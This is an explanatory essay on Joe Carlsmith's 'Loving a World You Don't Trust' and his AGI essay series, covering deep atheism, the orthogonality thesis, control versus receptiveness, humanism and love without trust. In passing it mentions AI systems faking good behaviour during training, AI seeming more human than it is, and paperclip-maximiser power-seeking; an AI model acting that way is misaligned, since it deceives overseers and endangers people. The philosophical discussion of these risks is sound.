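# Joe Carlsmith's "Loving a World You Don't Trust"

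## The essay series and the mistrust it starts from

*Loving a World You Don't Trust*, published on 18 June 2024, is the tenth and last essay in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Carlsmith asks how someone who does not expect nature, power or intelligence to turn out good can still love the world. He answers that because trust is a forecast and love is an attitude, a person can love the world without trusting it, while fighting what is bad in it and hoping to make it better.

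Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When he wrote the series, he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, he focused there on existential risk from advanced AI (the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster) and wrote reports on power-seeking AI and on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes Claude, to work on the document that sets out Claude's character and values.

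The ten essays came out between January and June 2024 and respond to a particular way of thinking about AI. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, his overview of the series, Carlsmith associates it chiefly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the worry that AI systems with the wrong goals could kill everyone. In the early essays, Carlsmith finds a deep mistrust of nature and intelligence behind that worry, and a wish for control that tends to grow out of the mistrust. He later asks how agents with different values can share power, and when it is acceptable to shape the values of those who come later. In the eighth and ninth essays, he defends humility and receptiveness. By then he had spent so long on the faults of control that he feared he had undersold the case for it, and the tenth essay is partly a correction. He gave the plainest statement of his reasoning in a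 lecture at Stanford on 1 October 2024, where he described the series as more of a meditation than a linear argument, then reduced its main thread to a single chart.

### Deep atheism

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith distinguishes ordinary or "shallow" atheism, the denial that an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God exists, from deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. A deep atheist stops relying on anything the way believers rely on God, and that can include parents, teachers, science and the good sense of their own civilisation.

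The reasoning begins with naturalism, here the claim that no perfect being underlies reality. If such a being had made everything, then everything that exists, even a child's leukaemia, would ultimately be good, even if nobody could see how. Without such a being, a thing may still be good, but its existence is no reason to think so.

Carlsmith adds an argument about priors, the probabilities a person assigns before looking at evidence. A few of the possible arrangements of matter in a room would be good (happy people, say), a few would be bad (people in pain), and nearly all would be meaningless clutter. So a process that nobody steers towards the good will most likely produce something neutral. He admits that this argument is loose, and it depends on what one values. Shaking a box of sand will disappoint someone who wanted a sandcastle, but will probably satisfy someone who wanted only an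 absence of suffering. Evidence soon matters more than priors, and the evidence about nature is grim. Wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Forest fires burned deer to death millions of years before humans existed, so human free will, a standard excuse for the evil in God's creation, cannot explain those deaths.

The other component is a view about values that Carlsmith calls moral anti-realism, which holds that there are no moral truths independent of the attitudes of agents. His argument needs only the narrower claim that intelligent agents do not come to share the same values as they grow more intelligent. When people reflect on ethics, they collect their intuitions, look for conflicts and revise. Carlsmith suggested at Stanford that an agent that cared only about paperclips could do the same and would end with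 a refined view of which bits of bent metal count as paperclips. Similarly, a chess engine gets better at chess without ever starting to help the poor. He also described a mind with a component that classifies states of affairs and a connection from that component to the mind's behaviour. An engineer could in principle connect any class of things to behaviour, and the mind would then pursue it. AI researchers call the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal the orthogonality thesis.

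The chess engine's failure to reflect on its aims proves little, because nobody built it to do so. The paperclip story depends on the assumption that an agent that starts out valuing paperclips will still value them after reflection, which is the point in dispute. The mechanical picture is a better illustration because it makes it plausible that very capable agents with pointless goals could exist, though it doesn't show how often real training would produce them.

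Together, these components imply that we can't rely on either nature or bare intelligence (the ability to reason and plan, apart from any particular values). Intelligence is itself a product of nature, and it serves whatever goals an agent has, so greater intelligence makes an agent with bad goals more dangerous.

In the lecture, Carlsmith added competition as a third object of mistrust and said he might revise the definition to include it. Competition among firms, species or AI systems rewards power, which is different from goodness, so it may not produce the good results some people expect. Competitors improve their chances whenever they give up some goodness for more power, so over time the winners tend to be those that did. Carlsmith had discussed this argument in the series' third essay, *When "yang" goes wrong*, where he took it from the blogger Scott Alexander. He noted there that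 the argument depends heavily on unsettled facts, such as how much goodness handicaps a competitor and how far agents smarter than humans would cooperate instead of fighting. A firm known for keeping its promises, for example, may win business because of it. The argument is a good reason not to rely on competition, but a weaker reason to expect it to destroy everything of value.

Even so, one source of goodness remains. Evolution is cruel, but it produced creatures who care about love, friendship and pleasure. People with these values, which Carlsmith calls "hearts", can use their intelligence for something good, and they may find that the people around them care about much the same things.

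### From mistrust to control

Carlsmith borrows yang and yin from Chinese thought to describe the choice that a deep atheist then faces. He uses yang for the active side of life (doing, steering, controlling) and yin for the receptive side (letting go, taking in, not-doing). He sets aside most of the terms' traditional associations, such as light and dark.

Carlsmith also describes much the same contrast using the five colours of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, which some people use to classify temperaments and institutions. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge and red for passion. Black stands for power and effectiveness, and is the colour closest to yang. Green is harder to define, but he connects it with environmentalism, tradition, humility, respect for what is given, and yin. Green people may speak of death as a part of life, while deep atheists tend to answer that it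 is simply bad.

Mistrust leads quickly to a desire for control. Letting go of something you care about usually means hoping that other processes will take care of it, and a deep atheist has little faith in other processes. Agents with different values would steer towards something else, so deep atheists can rely only on themselves. Yudkowsky's idea that value is fragile strengthens the desire for control. Libertarians and utilitarians agree about many practical choices today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe to suit their theory, the results might have little in common. The same reasoning applies to humans as well as machines. Your mother's values, pursued with unlimited power, might produce a universe as worthless to you as one full of paperclips, and Carlsmith said he had yet to hear an argument that humans, at least, would converge.

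Carlsmith thinks the resulting appetite for control is dangerous. It gives an agent reasons to seize what belongs to others, whether that agent is a paperclip maximiser or a utilitarian who wants to fill the world with happiness. It also encourages people to set the values of later generations, or of AI systems, by methods that would count as brainwashing if used on an adult human. And history, with Stalin as the obvious case, has made people wary of those who seek great power and promise to use it well. Carlsmith looks for a remedy in the norms that already help people with different values live together, which he groups under "niceness, liberalism and boundaries".

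These dangers don't make deep atheism false, and Carlsmith warns against rejecting a claim because someone could use it to justify something frightening. But they do weaken the argument from mistrust to control. A ruler who mistrusts every process that lacks a guarantee should notice that his own rule lacks one too. He may be wrong about the facts or about his own values, and power may change him. Mistrust that made no exception for oneself would favour dividing power at least as often as gathering it. Carlsmith also takes from the writer Kaj Sotala the point that vigilance uses up resources, and that the mere possibility of danger isn't enough to justify it. A person has to ask how likely the harm is and whether their own checking would improve on what others already do.

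Carlsmith's example of the opposite error is Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park. Treadwell petted the bears, talked to them and filmed them for hundreds of hours. He put no electric fence around his camp, and after using bear spray once, he felt such grief at the animal's pain that he refused to use it again. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who directed the documentary *Grizzly Man* from the footage, saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the bears' faces.

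In the first essay of the series, Carlsmith doesn't fully side with either man. He thinks bears are fellow creatures and strong candidates for moral concern, so Treadwell was right to approach them with care, but wrong about what they would do. Whether a creature deserves concern and whether it is safe to be near are separate questions. Treadwell concluded that bears were safe because they deserved concern, and Herzog came close to concluding that they didn't deserve concern because they were dangerous. Carlsmith expects AI systems to be harder to read than bears, since companies train them to seem human and some systems may have an incentive to seem more human than they are.

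### How much of it Carlsmith accepts

In the final essay, Carlsmith accepts that nobody is entitled to trust the world before looking at it. This follows from scout mindset, the aim of seeing things as they are, not as one would like them to be. Someone with this aim cannot rule out a hypothesis because it is too horrible, so reality could be as bad as the evidence permits. He finds deep atheists wholly on the side of yin only when they form beliefs, since any push towards a preferred answer would distort the result.

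Carlsmith also accepts the facts about death, suffering and the brutality of nature, and thinks they are enough to break certain kinds of trust in the universe. He would decide which kinds, and in which situations, by forecasting case by case. This qualifies the mistrust a great deal, because someone with scout mindset can still trust a parent, a hospital or an AI model whose record justifies it. Anti-realism is by far his best guess about ethics, though he is less confident in it than some deep atheists he knows. He wants people to be able to notice and respond if some form of moral realism is true, which is one more reason not to fix the values of the future too soon.

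With those qualifications, he is "quite sympathetic" to deep atheism about nature and bare intelligence. Something is trustworthy, in his sense, if it "can be counted on to end up good" or if one can safely let it be. Something can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A stone in a field will never amount to anything good, but it is safe to leave alone. A new technology might have a 99% chance of turning out splendidly and a 1% chance of killing everybody, and most people would want some control over it. In such cases, how much control makes sense depends far more on the stakes than on a general judgment about the universe.

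In *Notes on deep atheism*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) questions how dark that general verdict should be. He shares the atheism but calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He concedes that the laws of physics do not look friendly and that the universe at large seems indifferent or worse. Yet it has properties that nobody could have taken for granted. Small physical systems such as human beings can do mathematics, and can find simple theories that let them understand and improve their surroundings. Stable systems that maintain and copy themselves can arise and evolve. We can easily imagine universes that no inhabitant could understand or control. In ours, several billion people will have enough to eat for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy. Nielsen calls places where people can live like this friendly local enclaves.

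This corrects the picture of the shaken box of sand, because a world in which effort achieves so much is far from random clutter. It does less to restore trust. The enclaves Nielsen describes need constant defence by immune systems, courts and armies, and a deep atheist could take them as an argument for more yang. Nielsen also mentions a selection effect in a footnote, since people can ask the question only in a universe friendly enough to produce observers. And he doubts that his optimism is secure. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If that is right, the properties that make enclaves possible also bring them to an end. Nielsen regards belief in the hypothesis as a form of deep atheism, and the prospect of superintelligent AI has been testing his confidence.

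Moral realists dispute a different part of deep atheism, the claim that greater intelligence brings no agreement about the good. Carlsmith anticipated some of their objections, and he asks those who believe in moral truths beyond nature how anyone could know such truths. If these truths have no effect on nature, then evolution shaped human intuitions independently of them, and the intuitions would be correct only by luck. If people can learn these truths through reason, then sufficiently intelligent aliens and AI systems should arrive at human morality, just as we expect them to arrive at human mathematics. A realist may reply that a mind could know the truth and remain unmoved by it, but then realism offers little comfort about AI.

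This dilemma does not quite answer a stronger form of realism, which the comparison with mathematics suggests. Few people think that numbers belong to a separate realm we can only guess about. We would expect any advanced civilisation to have counting numbers and something like a number line, even if it had never used the axioms that human mathematicians prefer. Agents who have to live among other agents might arrive at certain moral rules in the same way, with no signal from beyond nature. Łukasz Stafiniak (2026) defends such a view in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He argues that moral facts are facts about the situation of beings who each have a perspective and live among others who have one, and that such beings can discover these facts by reflecting on what a perspective is, with the same abilities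 they use for logic. As evidence he cites moral progress, in which very different cultures have moved towards wider concern and less tolerance of cruelty.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. All those cultures consist of human beings with the same evolved capacity for sympathy, so we can learn little from their agreement about minds with a different origin. Understanding a perspective is also different from caring about it. A general planning an ambush thinks hard about how things look to the enemy, and a paperclip maximiser could do the same with humanity. Stafiniak allows that a powerful optimiser without the right architecture could be indifferent to value. On his own account, therefore, whether people can rely on a given AI system depends on how its makers built it. Someone who accepted his metaphysics entirely would still have reason to mistrust intelligence alone.

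## Why the essay defends action, anger and human effort

Carlsmith spends much of the series on the dangers of control, so in the last essay he praises yang directly to keep himself and his readers from over-correcting towards gentleness. He writes that it is easy to say soft and pretty things about tolerance and letting go, and to have people nod wisely in response. He opened the series with Treadwell's death partly to remind himself how dangerous misplaced receptiveness can be.

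### Black as seriousness

Carlsmith begins with black, the colour of power and effectiveness. He first sets aside what he dislikes in it, which is ego, cruelty, contempt, greed and the desire to dominate for its own sake, and calls what remains seriousness. A serious person doesn't pretend a task is easier or prettier than it is, and doesn't lose sight of the goal.

Yudkowsky calls the final virtue of a rational person "the void", and he explains it with a passage from Miyamoto Musashi, a seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman. Musashi taught that a fighter holding a sword must intend, above all, to cut the enemy. A fighter who thinks only of hitting, springing or touching may never cut anyone. Yudkowsky argues that every step of reasoning should likewise bring the thinker closer to the correct answer, and that having behaved properly doesn't excuse a wrong one.

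Carlsmith connects this with care. If you care about something, you have a stake in what happens to it, so you want your efforts to work. A donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria will ask whether the bed nets arrived and whether anyone slept under them. If she feels satisfied before she knows, she may have cared mostly about giving. Carlsmith sees this concern with results as central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. He thinks people who say they want to help should show some of the discipline of a soldier whose friends will die if he is wrong.

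Carlsmith also praises strength, health, abundance, economic growth and technology, and notes that one person's gain in wealth or power need not be another's loss. Aaron Gertler told him that the card game associates several of these things more with green. Carlsmith accepts the correction but replies that much of their appeal comes from the power they bring. The colours are defined loosely enough to allow either classification, and the point about care doesn't depend on them.

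### "Bad things are bad"

The next defence comes from deep atheism. People drawn to green often look for something holy in nature. Because nature is full of death and decay, they tend to look for a place for these too, as the dark half of a whole or as things that have their season. A deep atheist doesn't have to revere nature and can say that a bad thing is just bad.

Carlsmith's main example is an essay that Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky refuses the usual consolations. He writes that Yehuda did not "pass on" and is not resting in peace, because Yehuda no longer exists. Yudkowsky would be angry at God if there were one. Instead, he is angry at the order of things that permits such deaths, and he wants to change it. He counts 1.8 deaths per second, or 55 million a year, and calls death the enemy. Carlsmith thinks the essay may be the best thing Yudkowsky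 has written.

Carlsmith also thinks we should try to understand what we fight, including its connections with things we love, and that few things are purely bad. But we seldom have time to understand an evil fully before we must decide what to do about it, and he thinks the right decision is sometimes to kill, as with cancer cells or invading Nazi soldiers. In his Stanford lecture, he used the example of smallpox, which was as natural as any forest and which people eradicated. He also argued there that a naive defender of nature has trouble distinguishing a cure for cancer from an end to death, since cancer and death are both natural.

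This is a good argument against one reason for accepting death, but it doesn't address others. A person might think that ninety years is long enough, or that the old should make room for the young, without believing that nature is sacred. Yehuda's death doesn't test those views, because hardly anyone thinks that nineteen years is enough. Carlsmith's claim is about honesty, and he says he isn't trying to settle the merits of death. While writing the series, he remembered what an indifferent universe means and lost his taste for something he had been saying about yin. He had a similar experience at the Second World War memorial in Washington, where a wall has four thousand gold stars, each for a hundred American soldiers who died. He didn't want to forget that some good things had come through fighting and through those deaths.

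### Harry and the dementor

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is Yudkowsky's retelling of Harry Potter, in which Harry has studied science. Its dementors are cloaked creatures that drain warmth and happiness from people. Everyone tells Harry that nobody can destroy them. A wizard can only hold them off with a Patronus, a glowing animal conjured by thinking a happy thought.

Harry fails to cast the Patronus Charm, and a dementor nearly destroys everything good in him. After a friend helps him and a phoenix nurses him, he looks at the dementor again and realizes that dementors are a kind of shadow cast by death. He also sees that the usual charm is limited because it works by shutting the dementor out of the wizard's mind. The Patronus takes the form of an animal because animals don't know that they will die. Harry has trained himself not to shelter in ignorance, so he keeps looking,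 and thinks of the Earth seen from space and of distant descendants who will weep when they learn that death ever existed. His Patronus takes the shape of a human being and destroys the dementor, leaving an empty cloak.

Carlsmith considers this the best scene in the book. Harry takes in a terrible fact without flinching and then acts on it, which combines the receptivity and action that Carlsmith's series often treats separately. But Carlsmith thinks Harry shows too much contempt when he calls the dementors "little nuisances" beside the future he imagines. The complaint is fair, because contempt makes it easy to underestimate an opponent, and Treadwell's case shows how dangerous that can be. Yudkowsky also wrote the rules of the magic, so he could ensure that courage and clear sight would win. The scene illustrates an attitude worth having, but it isn't evidence that the attitude will succeed,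 since people outside the book can look at death just as steadily and still die.

### Humanism

Carlsmith calls the wider outlook behind these examples humanism, though he isn't quite happy with the word because it suggests a preference for the human species. He has in mind something closer to the project of the Enlightenment. His humanists recognize that the universe is indifferent and work together to make life in it better. They can care a great deal about animals, and even an AI system whose values differ from ours could be a humanist in this sense.

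Carlsmith takes his first picture of this outlook from the secular solstice, a winter gathering held by the community around Yudkowsky. People huddle around a campfire on a cold night and celebrate the steps humanity has taken out of the dark. Carlsmith loves the stars, as many humanists do, but he thinks the reaction of his friends who find space bleak fits deep atheism more naturally. Forests are brutal, but compared with the space around the Earth, even a forest is part of the campfire. Green, he writes, is only a thin film on a speck of dust. Humanists tend the fire together and try to see and travel further into the dark.

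Carlsmith also associates humanism with adulthood, meaning self-reliance and responsibility for one's actions. Immanuel Kant described the Enlightenment as humanity's emergence from "self-imposed immaturity". For Carlsmith, this idea carries excitement as well as duty, as if the world had just become open to explore. He admits that the historical Enlightenment may not have felt like this.

Carlsmith doesn't require such a humanist to be an atheist. Several Enlightenment thinkers believed in God. Even if a God had made the world, that alone would give him no moral authority, so people would still have to judge him for themselves. In Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*, some sort of God exists and the heroes defy him. For Carlsmith, humanism therefore depends on how people respond to reality, whatever they find there.

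Carlsmith's preferred humanism is a form of deep atheism, so it best suits theists who share its mistrust. Someone who thinks God is absent, limited or cruel can accept the whole outlook, because such a God offers nothing to rely on. A believer in a perfectly good and all-powerful God can work just as hard to cure disease, but will find it hard to say that a child's leukaemia is bad and nothing more.

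### Prior Walter asks for more life

Carlsmith finds a God of this kind in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Prior Walter is a gay man in New York in the 1980s. He has AIDS, which kills almost everyone who has it at the time, and his friends are dying. An angel visits him and tells him that God has abandoned heaven and that the world is collapsing. She appoints him prophet of stasis, with the message that human beings must stop moving, migrating and exploring.

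Prior first tries to throw the Angel out. When they meet again, he wrestles her down and insists that she withdraw the prophecy and bless him. He then climbs to heaven, where the angels argue that death would be a mercy because it would spare people the horrors to come. Prior doesn't dispute their forecast. He says he has lived through terrible times, and others live through much worse, but they go on living anyway. He wants more life, and he tells the angels that if God ever comes back, they should sue him.

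Prior's answer is powerful largely because he claims so little. He has no theory that makes sense of his suffering, and he calls his own hope inadequate. The angels don't persuade him because they have weighed life against death for people who can do so themselves, and who keep choosing life. Not everyone in great pain makes that choice, and a person who chose differently would not be making a logical mistake. But Prior's refusal shows that someone can know how bad life can get and still want to go on living.

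In the last scene of *Angels in America*, Prior Walter has lived with AIDS for five years. He stands by the Bethesda Fountain in Central Park, named after a biblical fountain that is supposed to flow again at the end of days and heal everyone. He announces that "the Great Work begins". Carlsmith thinks the work began long ago and that we are in the middle of it.

Carlsmith gives two facts in a footnote to show that the work achieves something. The ozone layer, whose loss one character in the play dreads, is now recovering, and deaths from HIV/AIDS worldwide, he writes, have halved since 2005. The second claim is now an understatement. According to *Global HIV statistics* (2026), a fact sheet from the UN programme UNAIDS, about 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025. That is 73% below the 2004 peak of 2.1 million and less than half the 2010 figure of 1.3 million. The estimates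 have wide margins, but even the highest for 2025 (780,000) is less than half the lowest for 2004 (1.6 million). Treatment explains much of the fall. The number of people taking HIV drugs rose from 7.6 million in 2010 to 32.1 million by the end of 2025.

Prior also tells the audience that "the world only spins forward", but recent events count against this. International funding for HIV programmes fell by 18% in 2025. About 446,000 fewer people received drugs that prevent infection than in the year before, as Global Issues reported in *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026), and the worst effects of the cuts may still be to come. UNAIDS's director, Winnie Byanyima, writes in her foreword to the programme's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) that progress is "never inevitable" and that people have to fight for it. Her view fits Carlsmith's humanism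 better than Prior's, because a world that moved forward by itself would not need anyone's effort.

Carlsmith writes that people can do more of this work, then adds in a footnote, "Except, maybe, on cosmic scales." He doesn't elaborate, but the caution is sensible, because twenty years of success against one disease on one planet are very little evidence of what intelligent life can achieve over billions of years.

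### Telling good yang from bad

Carlsmith defends yang almost entirely through examples, and he gives no rule for recognising the dangerous kind. He does exclude vices such as cruelty and the pursuit of power for its own sake, but this doesn't help much with the danger that the earlier essays focused on. A paperclip maximiser needn't be cruel, and it wants power only as a way to make paperclips. It pursues that goal as single-mindedly as the swordsman Musashi advises, "whatever the means". Seriousness doesn't rule out the dangerous kind either, since Stalin's admirers could have called him serious.

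The examples are also easy ones, since nobody defends smallpox and few people object to fighting an invading army. Together with the norms Carlsmith recommends elsewhere for living with people whose values differ from ours, they suggest a rough test. Force is easiest to justify against something that has no point of view, such as a virus, or against someone who is attacking others, and much harder to justify against a neighbour who merely wants something different. This test sorts his examples correctly but leaves difficult cases open. A health officer who is right about smallpox still has to decide what to do about people who refuse the vaccine. Carlsmith would probably accept this, since he says that the real work of wisdom lies in particular cases. Judgment often grows out of examples, as in medicine and law, but doctors and judges learn from hard cases as well as easy ones.

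One of Carlsmith's readers suggested that John Stuart Mill had proposed a similar active, humanistic religion in "Utility of Religion", an essay Mill wrote in the 1850s and never published himself. The resemblance is close in places. Mill compares human experience to a small island in a boundless sea, and Carlsmith imagines his humanists on an island in a black sea. Mill also thinks that people would keep their moral truths even if they believed they came from nowhere higher than "wise and noble human hearts". But he is more cautious about God than the reader implies, since he suggests admitting that some subjects lie beyond human knowledge. He also doesn't treat death as the enemy, and near the end of the essay he guesses that people in a happier age might find the idea of living forever more burdensome than the idea of ceasing to exist.

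Mill and Carlsmith differ most on method. Mill believes that religion has drawn most of its power from authority, early education and public opinion, and that a morality without gods could use all three. He admires how Sparta raised its citizens to be devoted to the state, and he thinks education can suppress any natural inclination. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *John Stuart Mill on the "religion of humanity" (c. 1858)*, he argues that if a society could train people to feel that their country's good was the great duty of life, it could train them to feel the same duty towards the good of all. Carlsmith worried earlier in the series about people setting the values of later generations. Mill was a great defender of individual liberty and his purpose here was generous, but he took Sparta, a military state, as his model for shaping children's feelings.

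## How one can love what one does not trust

Carlsmith's central argument is that trust, as he defines it, is a forecast of how something will behave, and such a forecast leaves much of one's attitude towards that thing undecided. So a person who expects little of the world may still love it, revere it, stay loyal to it or forgive it.

Carlsmith supports the second step with three cases. You may not trust a bear enough to leave your bear spray behind, but you don't have to see its eyes as dead. You can love your five-year-old son without trusting him to manage your finances. A mountain can be beautiful even though it might kill you if you tried to climb it. In each case, you can have the attitude without the trust because the attitude responds to what the thing is like now, while trust depends on what you expect it to do. The mountain case also shows that you can have this attitude toward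 something without a mind.

These cases are easier than the one they are meant to illuminate, because you can carry the spray, keep the bank card and stay off the mountain, but nobody can keep a safe distance from reality as a whole. The parent in the second case is also stronger than the child. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith had compared the person to the child instead. He wrote about the comfort of resting in God as a child rests in its mother's arms, and observed that bowing, worshipping, resting and receiving go together with a kind of trust. In the last essay, the person is the parent and the world is the child they love.

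The change matters because some attitudes do depend on what we expect to happen. A child with an unreliable mother may love her deeply, but he can't relax in her care as other children do. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports love and reverence for the deep atheist, but not the comfort that believers often find in them. He seems to accept this, since he says deep atheism offers no such comforts.

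### From horror to wonder

Carlsmith had been thinking about this kind of love for years. In an earlier essay, *Problems of evil*, he recalls becoming interested in Buddhism at the end of high school, and in Christianity and other traditions early in college. He no longer thinks much about most of the arguments over God's existence that occupied him then, but he kept thinking about the problem of evil because it seemed relevant even without a God.

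Carlsmith calls an attitude more existential the more of reality it tries to cover. A visitor to a hospital may see one man suffering. She may also see in his suffering the sickness of a whole society, or even what Carlsmith calls "the poison of being itself". Existential positive is reverence or affirmation at the largest scale, and it doesn't require belief in God. Carlsmith thinks it describes him. He doesn't trust the Real, his word for reality as a whole, to be good, but it doesn't strike him as blank either. The experiences he cares about most feel to him like movements towards the Real, and he gives this as his reason for opposing experience machines, imaginary devices that would feed a person a pleasant but false life.

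Carlsmith explains the idea with a rough spectrum that runs from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer, to Carl Sagan, the astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*. Lovecraft wrote that humanity lives on "a placid island of ignorance" amid black seas. He thought that if people pieced their knowledge together, they would go mad or flee into a new dark age. On this view people are better off not knowing, so Lovecraft would have reason to choose an experience machine. Sagan looked at the same cold and indifferent universe with wonder.

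A person can also take a neutral attitude between them, and find the universe as a whole blank and perhaps boring. Carlsmith remembers a talk at his university's atheist club in which the speaker suggested that atheists replace religious meaning with something like ultimate frisbee, which is fun and creates community. He has nothing against frisbee, but he thinks people with this outlook have stopped paying attention to most of what exists.

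Carlsmith admits in a footnote that a single line is too simple to represent these attitudes. It would place a man who never thinks about the universe in the middle, along with a nihilist who thinks about it constantly and finds it meaningless. Carlsmith suggests separating how much of reality an attitude covers from whether it is positive or negative, and perhaps adding its intensity as a third dimension. His complaint about the frisbee speaker then concerns coverage and intensity, while his disagreement with Lovecraft is about whether the response should be positive.

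Werner Herzog mistrusts nature but also reveres it. He saw only indifference in the bears that Treadwell loved, and his view of nature is very dark. Yet when he filmed divers in Antarctica for *Encounters at the End of the World*, he treated the place as holy. The divers descend under the ice into what they call the cathedral, and Herzog compares them to priests preparing for mass. Yudkowsky, too, often describes what he values in terms of minds that can look at the universe in wonder. These examples are enough to show that mistrust and reverence can coexist in one person, which is all the argument requires at this stage.

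### How love treats faults

Reverence for reality seems to extend to cancer and genocide, since they are as real as the stars. Carlsmith first answers that people direct their reverence at particular things, such as music, old abbeys and light in the trees, and seldom at greasy forks or parasites. But he wants existential positive to be more than a list of the good things in the world. He thinks it also includes particular ways of responding to what is bad, and he describes several.

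The first comes from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who distinguished between father love and mother love. In his account, the father loves the child if it meets a standard, while the mother stays close to the child even when she sees its faults. Carlsmith notes that actual parents of either sex can love in both ways, and suggests the names "assessment love" and "acceptance love". Both parents can know the same things about the child, and neither would trust the child with the family's money. The mother is no more optimistic than the father, but she doesn't give up on the child when its prospects are poor. Carlsmith compares father love to the part of population ethics that judges whether a whole world is better or worse than nothing, a judgment that mother love doesn't depend on.

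G. K. Chesterton, an English Christian writer, described something similar in *Orthodoxy*, where he compared his acceptance of the universe to patriotism. He saw the world as the family's fortress, which the family has more reason to stay in when things go badly, and not as "a lodging-house at Brighton", which a guest may leave because it is miserable. He thought that once you love a thing, its gladness is a reason to love it and its sadness is a reason to love it more. He wanted people to hate and love the world heartily at the same time, rather than let the two feelings cancel out into a grumbling contentment.

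Carlsmith finds this loyalty in Prior Walter, the hero of *Angels in America*. Prior has no symptoms in heaven, but when he decides to leave, the pain in his legs comes back, his lungs tighten and his sight clouds over. He tells the angels that he will take his illness and his death with him, because "The earth's my home, and I want to go home." This partly answers the worry about safe distance, since Prior has been offered a way out of the world and returns to it knowing that he will suffer there.

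Loyalty of this kind can also trap people. A woman whose husband beats her may tell herself that his misery is a reason to love him more, and Chesterton's fortress gives her no reason to leave. Carlsmith says that most loyalties need limits and that talk of unconditional love quickly becomes careless. He doesn't say where the limits lie, but the distinction between love and trust helps somewhat. She can still love her husband while correctly predicting that he will hit her again, and she should use that prediction to decide whether to keep living with him.

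Innocence, by contrast, changes how one sees the fault. Evolution produces great cruelty, but through genes that copy themselves mindlessly. If you are angry at a predator and trace its behaviour back through its body and neurons to its genes and atoms, you eventually reach something nobody could sensibly blame. Carlsmith quotes the writer Annie Dillard, who calls nature's silence "its one remark", and he finds the world easier to love when he can hear that silence.

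Only someone who thinks that no mind made the world can see it this way. C. S. Lewis, a Christian, couldn't when his wife died of cancer. In *A Grief Observed*, which Nielsen discusses, Lewis was less afraid that materialism was true than that human beings were rats in a laboratory. If they were, whoever designed the experiment would be to blame for it. Even for an atheist, though, innocence removes a reason to hate something without giving a reason to love it. Few people love the smallpox virus, for example, although it was innocent.

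Carlsmith warns against tracing causes in this way to deny human responsibility, even though murderers are made of atoms too. Unlike nature, people know that they cause pain, and sometimes they cause it anyway. For them he turns to forgiveness, which presupposes guilt. As he puts it, Jesus came to forgive people, which is different from declaring them innocent.

Carlsmith's example is the death of Roy Cohn in *Angels in America*. Cohn, a lawyer who helped send Ethel Rosenberg to the electric chair, is dying of AIDS in hospital when her ghost visits him. She says she came to see whether she could forgive him, but she can only enjoy his misery. Cohn then pretends to be delirious. He calls her his mother, says he is frightened and sorry, and asks her to sing. She pities him and sings. He pretends to die, springs up to gloat that he has tricked her, and then really dies.

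Cohn's nurse, Belize, asks Louis to say Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead, for Cohn. Louis is a secular Jew who hates Cohn. Belize argues that forgiveness doesn't count if it's easy, and that forgiveness may be where love and justice finally meet. Louis begins but can't remember the words, so the ghost of Ethel Rosenberg supplies them. They finish the prayer together, and both add "you son of a bitch".

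The two kindnesses in the scene differ as Carlsmith's argument requires, because only the first depends on trust. Ethel sang to Cohn because she believed he was sorry, and he made a fool of her. By the time she prays for him, she has no illusions left, so there is no trust for him to betray. Carlsmith points out that the prayer is also safe because Cohn is dead, and forgiveness is easier once you have won. Forgiveness can be the wrong response to an evil that is still winning, and the essay's earlier defence of action and anger is a better guide in that case.

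### The case of hell

Carlsmith won't rule out a horrible reality in advance, so he has to ask whether he would still revere reality if it were hell. Some spiritual outlooks would find a glory even there. Others deny that hell is really possible, much as someone might think that mathematics had to be beautiful. Carlsmith accepts neither view. Hell would exist as much as anything else does, so a person who revered mere existence would have to revere it. He concludes that people revere "Being in some particular form". He thinks we should destroy hell. We can love the people in it and what it could have been, but in his view nobody can love what it is without betraying their own heart.

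Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes the love conditional, and he repeats the writer Katja Grace's joke that only conditions separate her from the worms. But love can have conditions without rising and falling with performance. An employer's regard for a salesman may fall with every missed target, while a friendship may survive hundreds of disappointments and still end if one friend tries to kill the other. Fromm's mother love can have a limit like the friendship's and still differ from father love, because within that limit it doesn't depend on performance.

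A more serious difficulty is knowing which side of the limit the world is on. Deciding that something is hell requires an assessment, which belongs to father love, so mother love applies only within a limit that depends on father love. Hardly anyone can assess reality as a whole, since people know only a little about one planet over a short time. If reverence for the whole is appropriate only when the whole isn't hell, then someone who reveres it needs at least a modest expectation that it isn't. That expectation is a forecast, even though it is weaker than a forecast that the world will turn out well.

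Carlsmith could reply that he loves the world as far as he has encountered it, and that he would withdraw that love if he learned enough to the contrary. This would be consistent, but it claims less than reverence for the Real. It fits Prior, who calls the earth his home and makes no claim about the rest of the universe. Carlsmith also hints at a larger claim in a footnote, where he suspects that if there were any way to love hell, it would come from the silence beneath things. He doesn't develop this thought, which is in tension with his statement that one can't love hell.

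The small hells that already exist are easier to reconcile with loving the world. A torture chamber is part of the world, but a person who loves the world can want to demolish the chamber, just as a man who loves his wife can want surgeons to remove her tumour.

### Feelings that began among people

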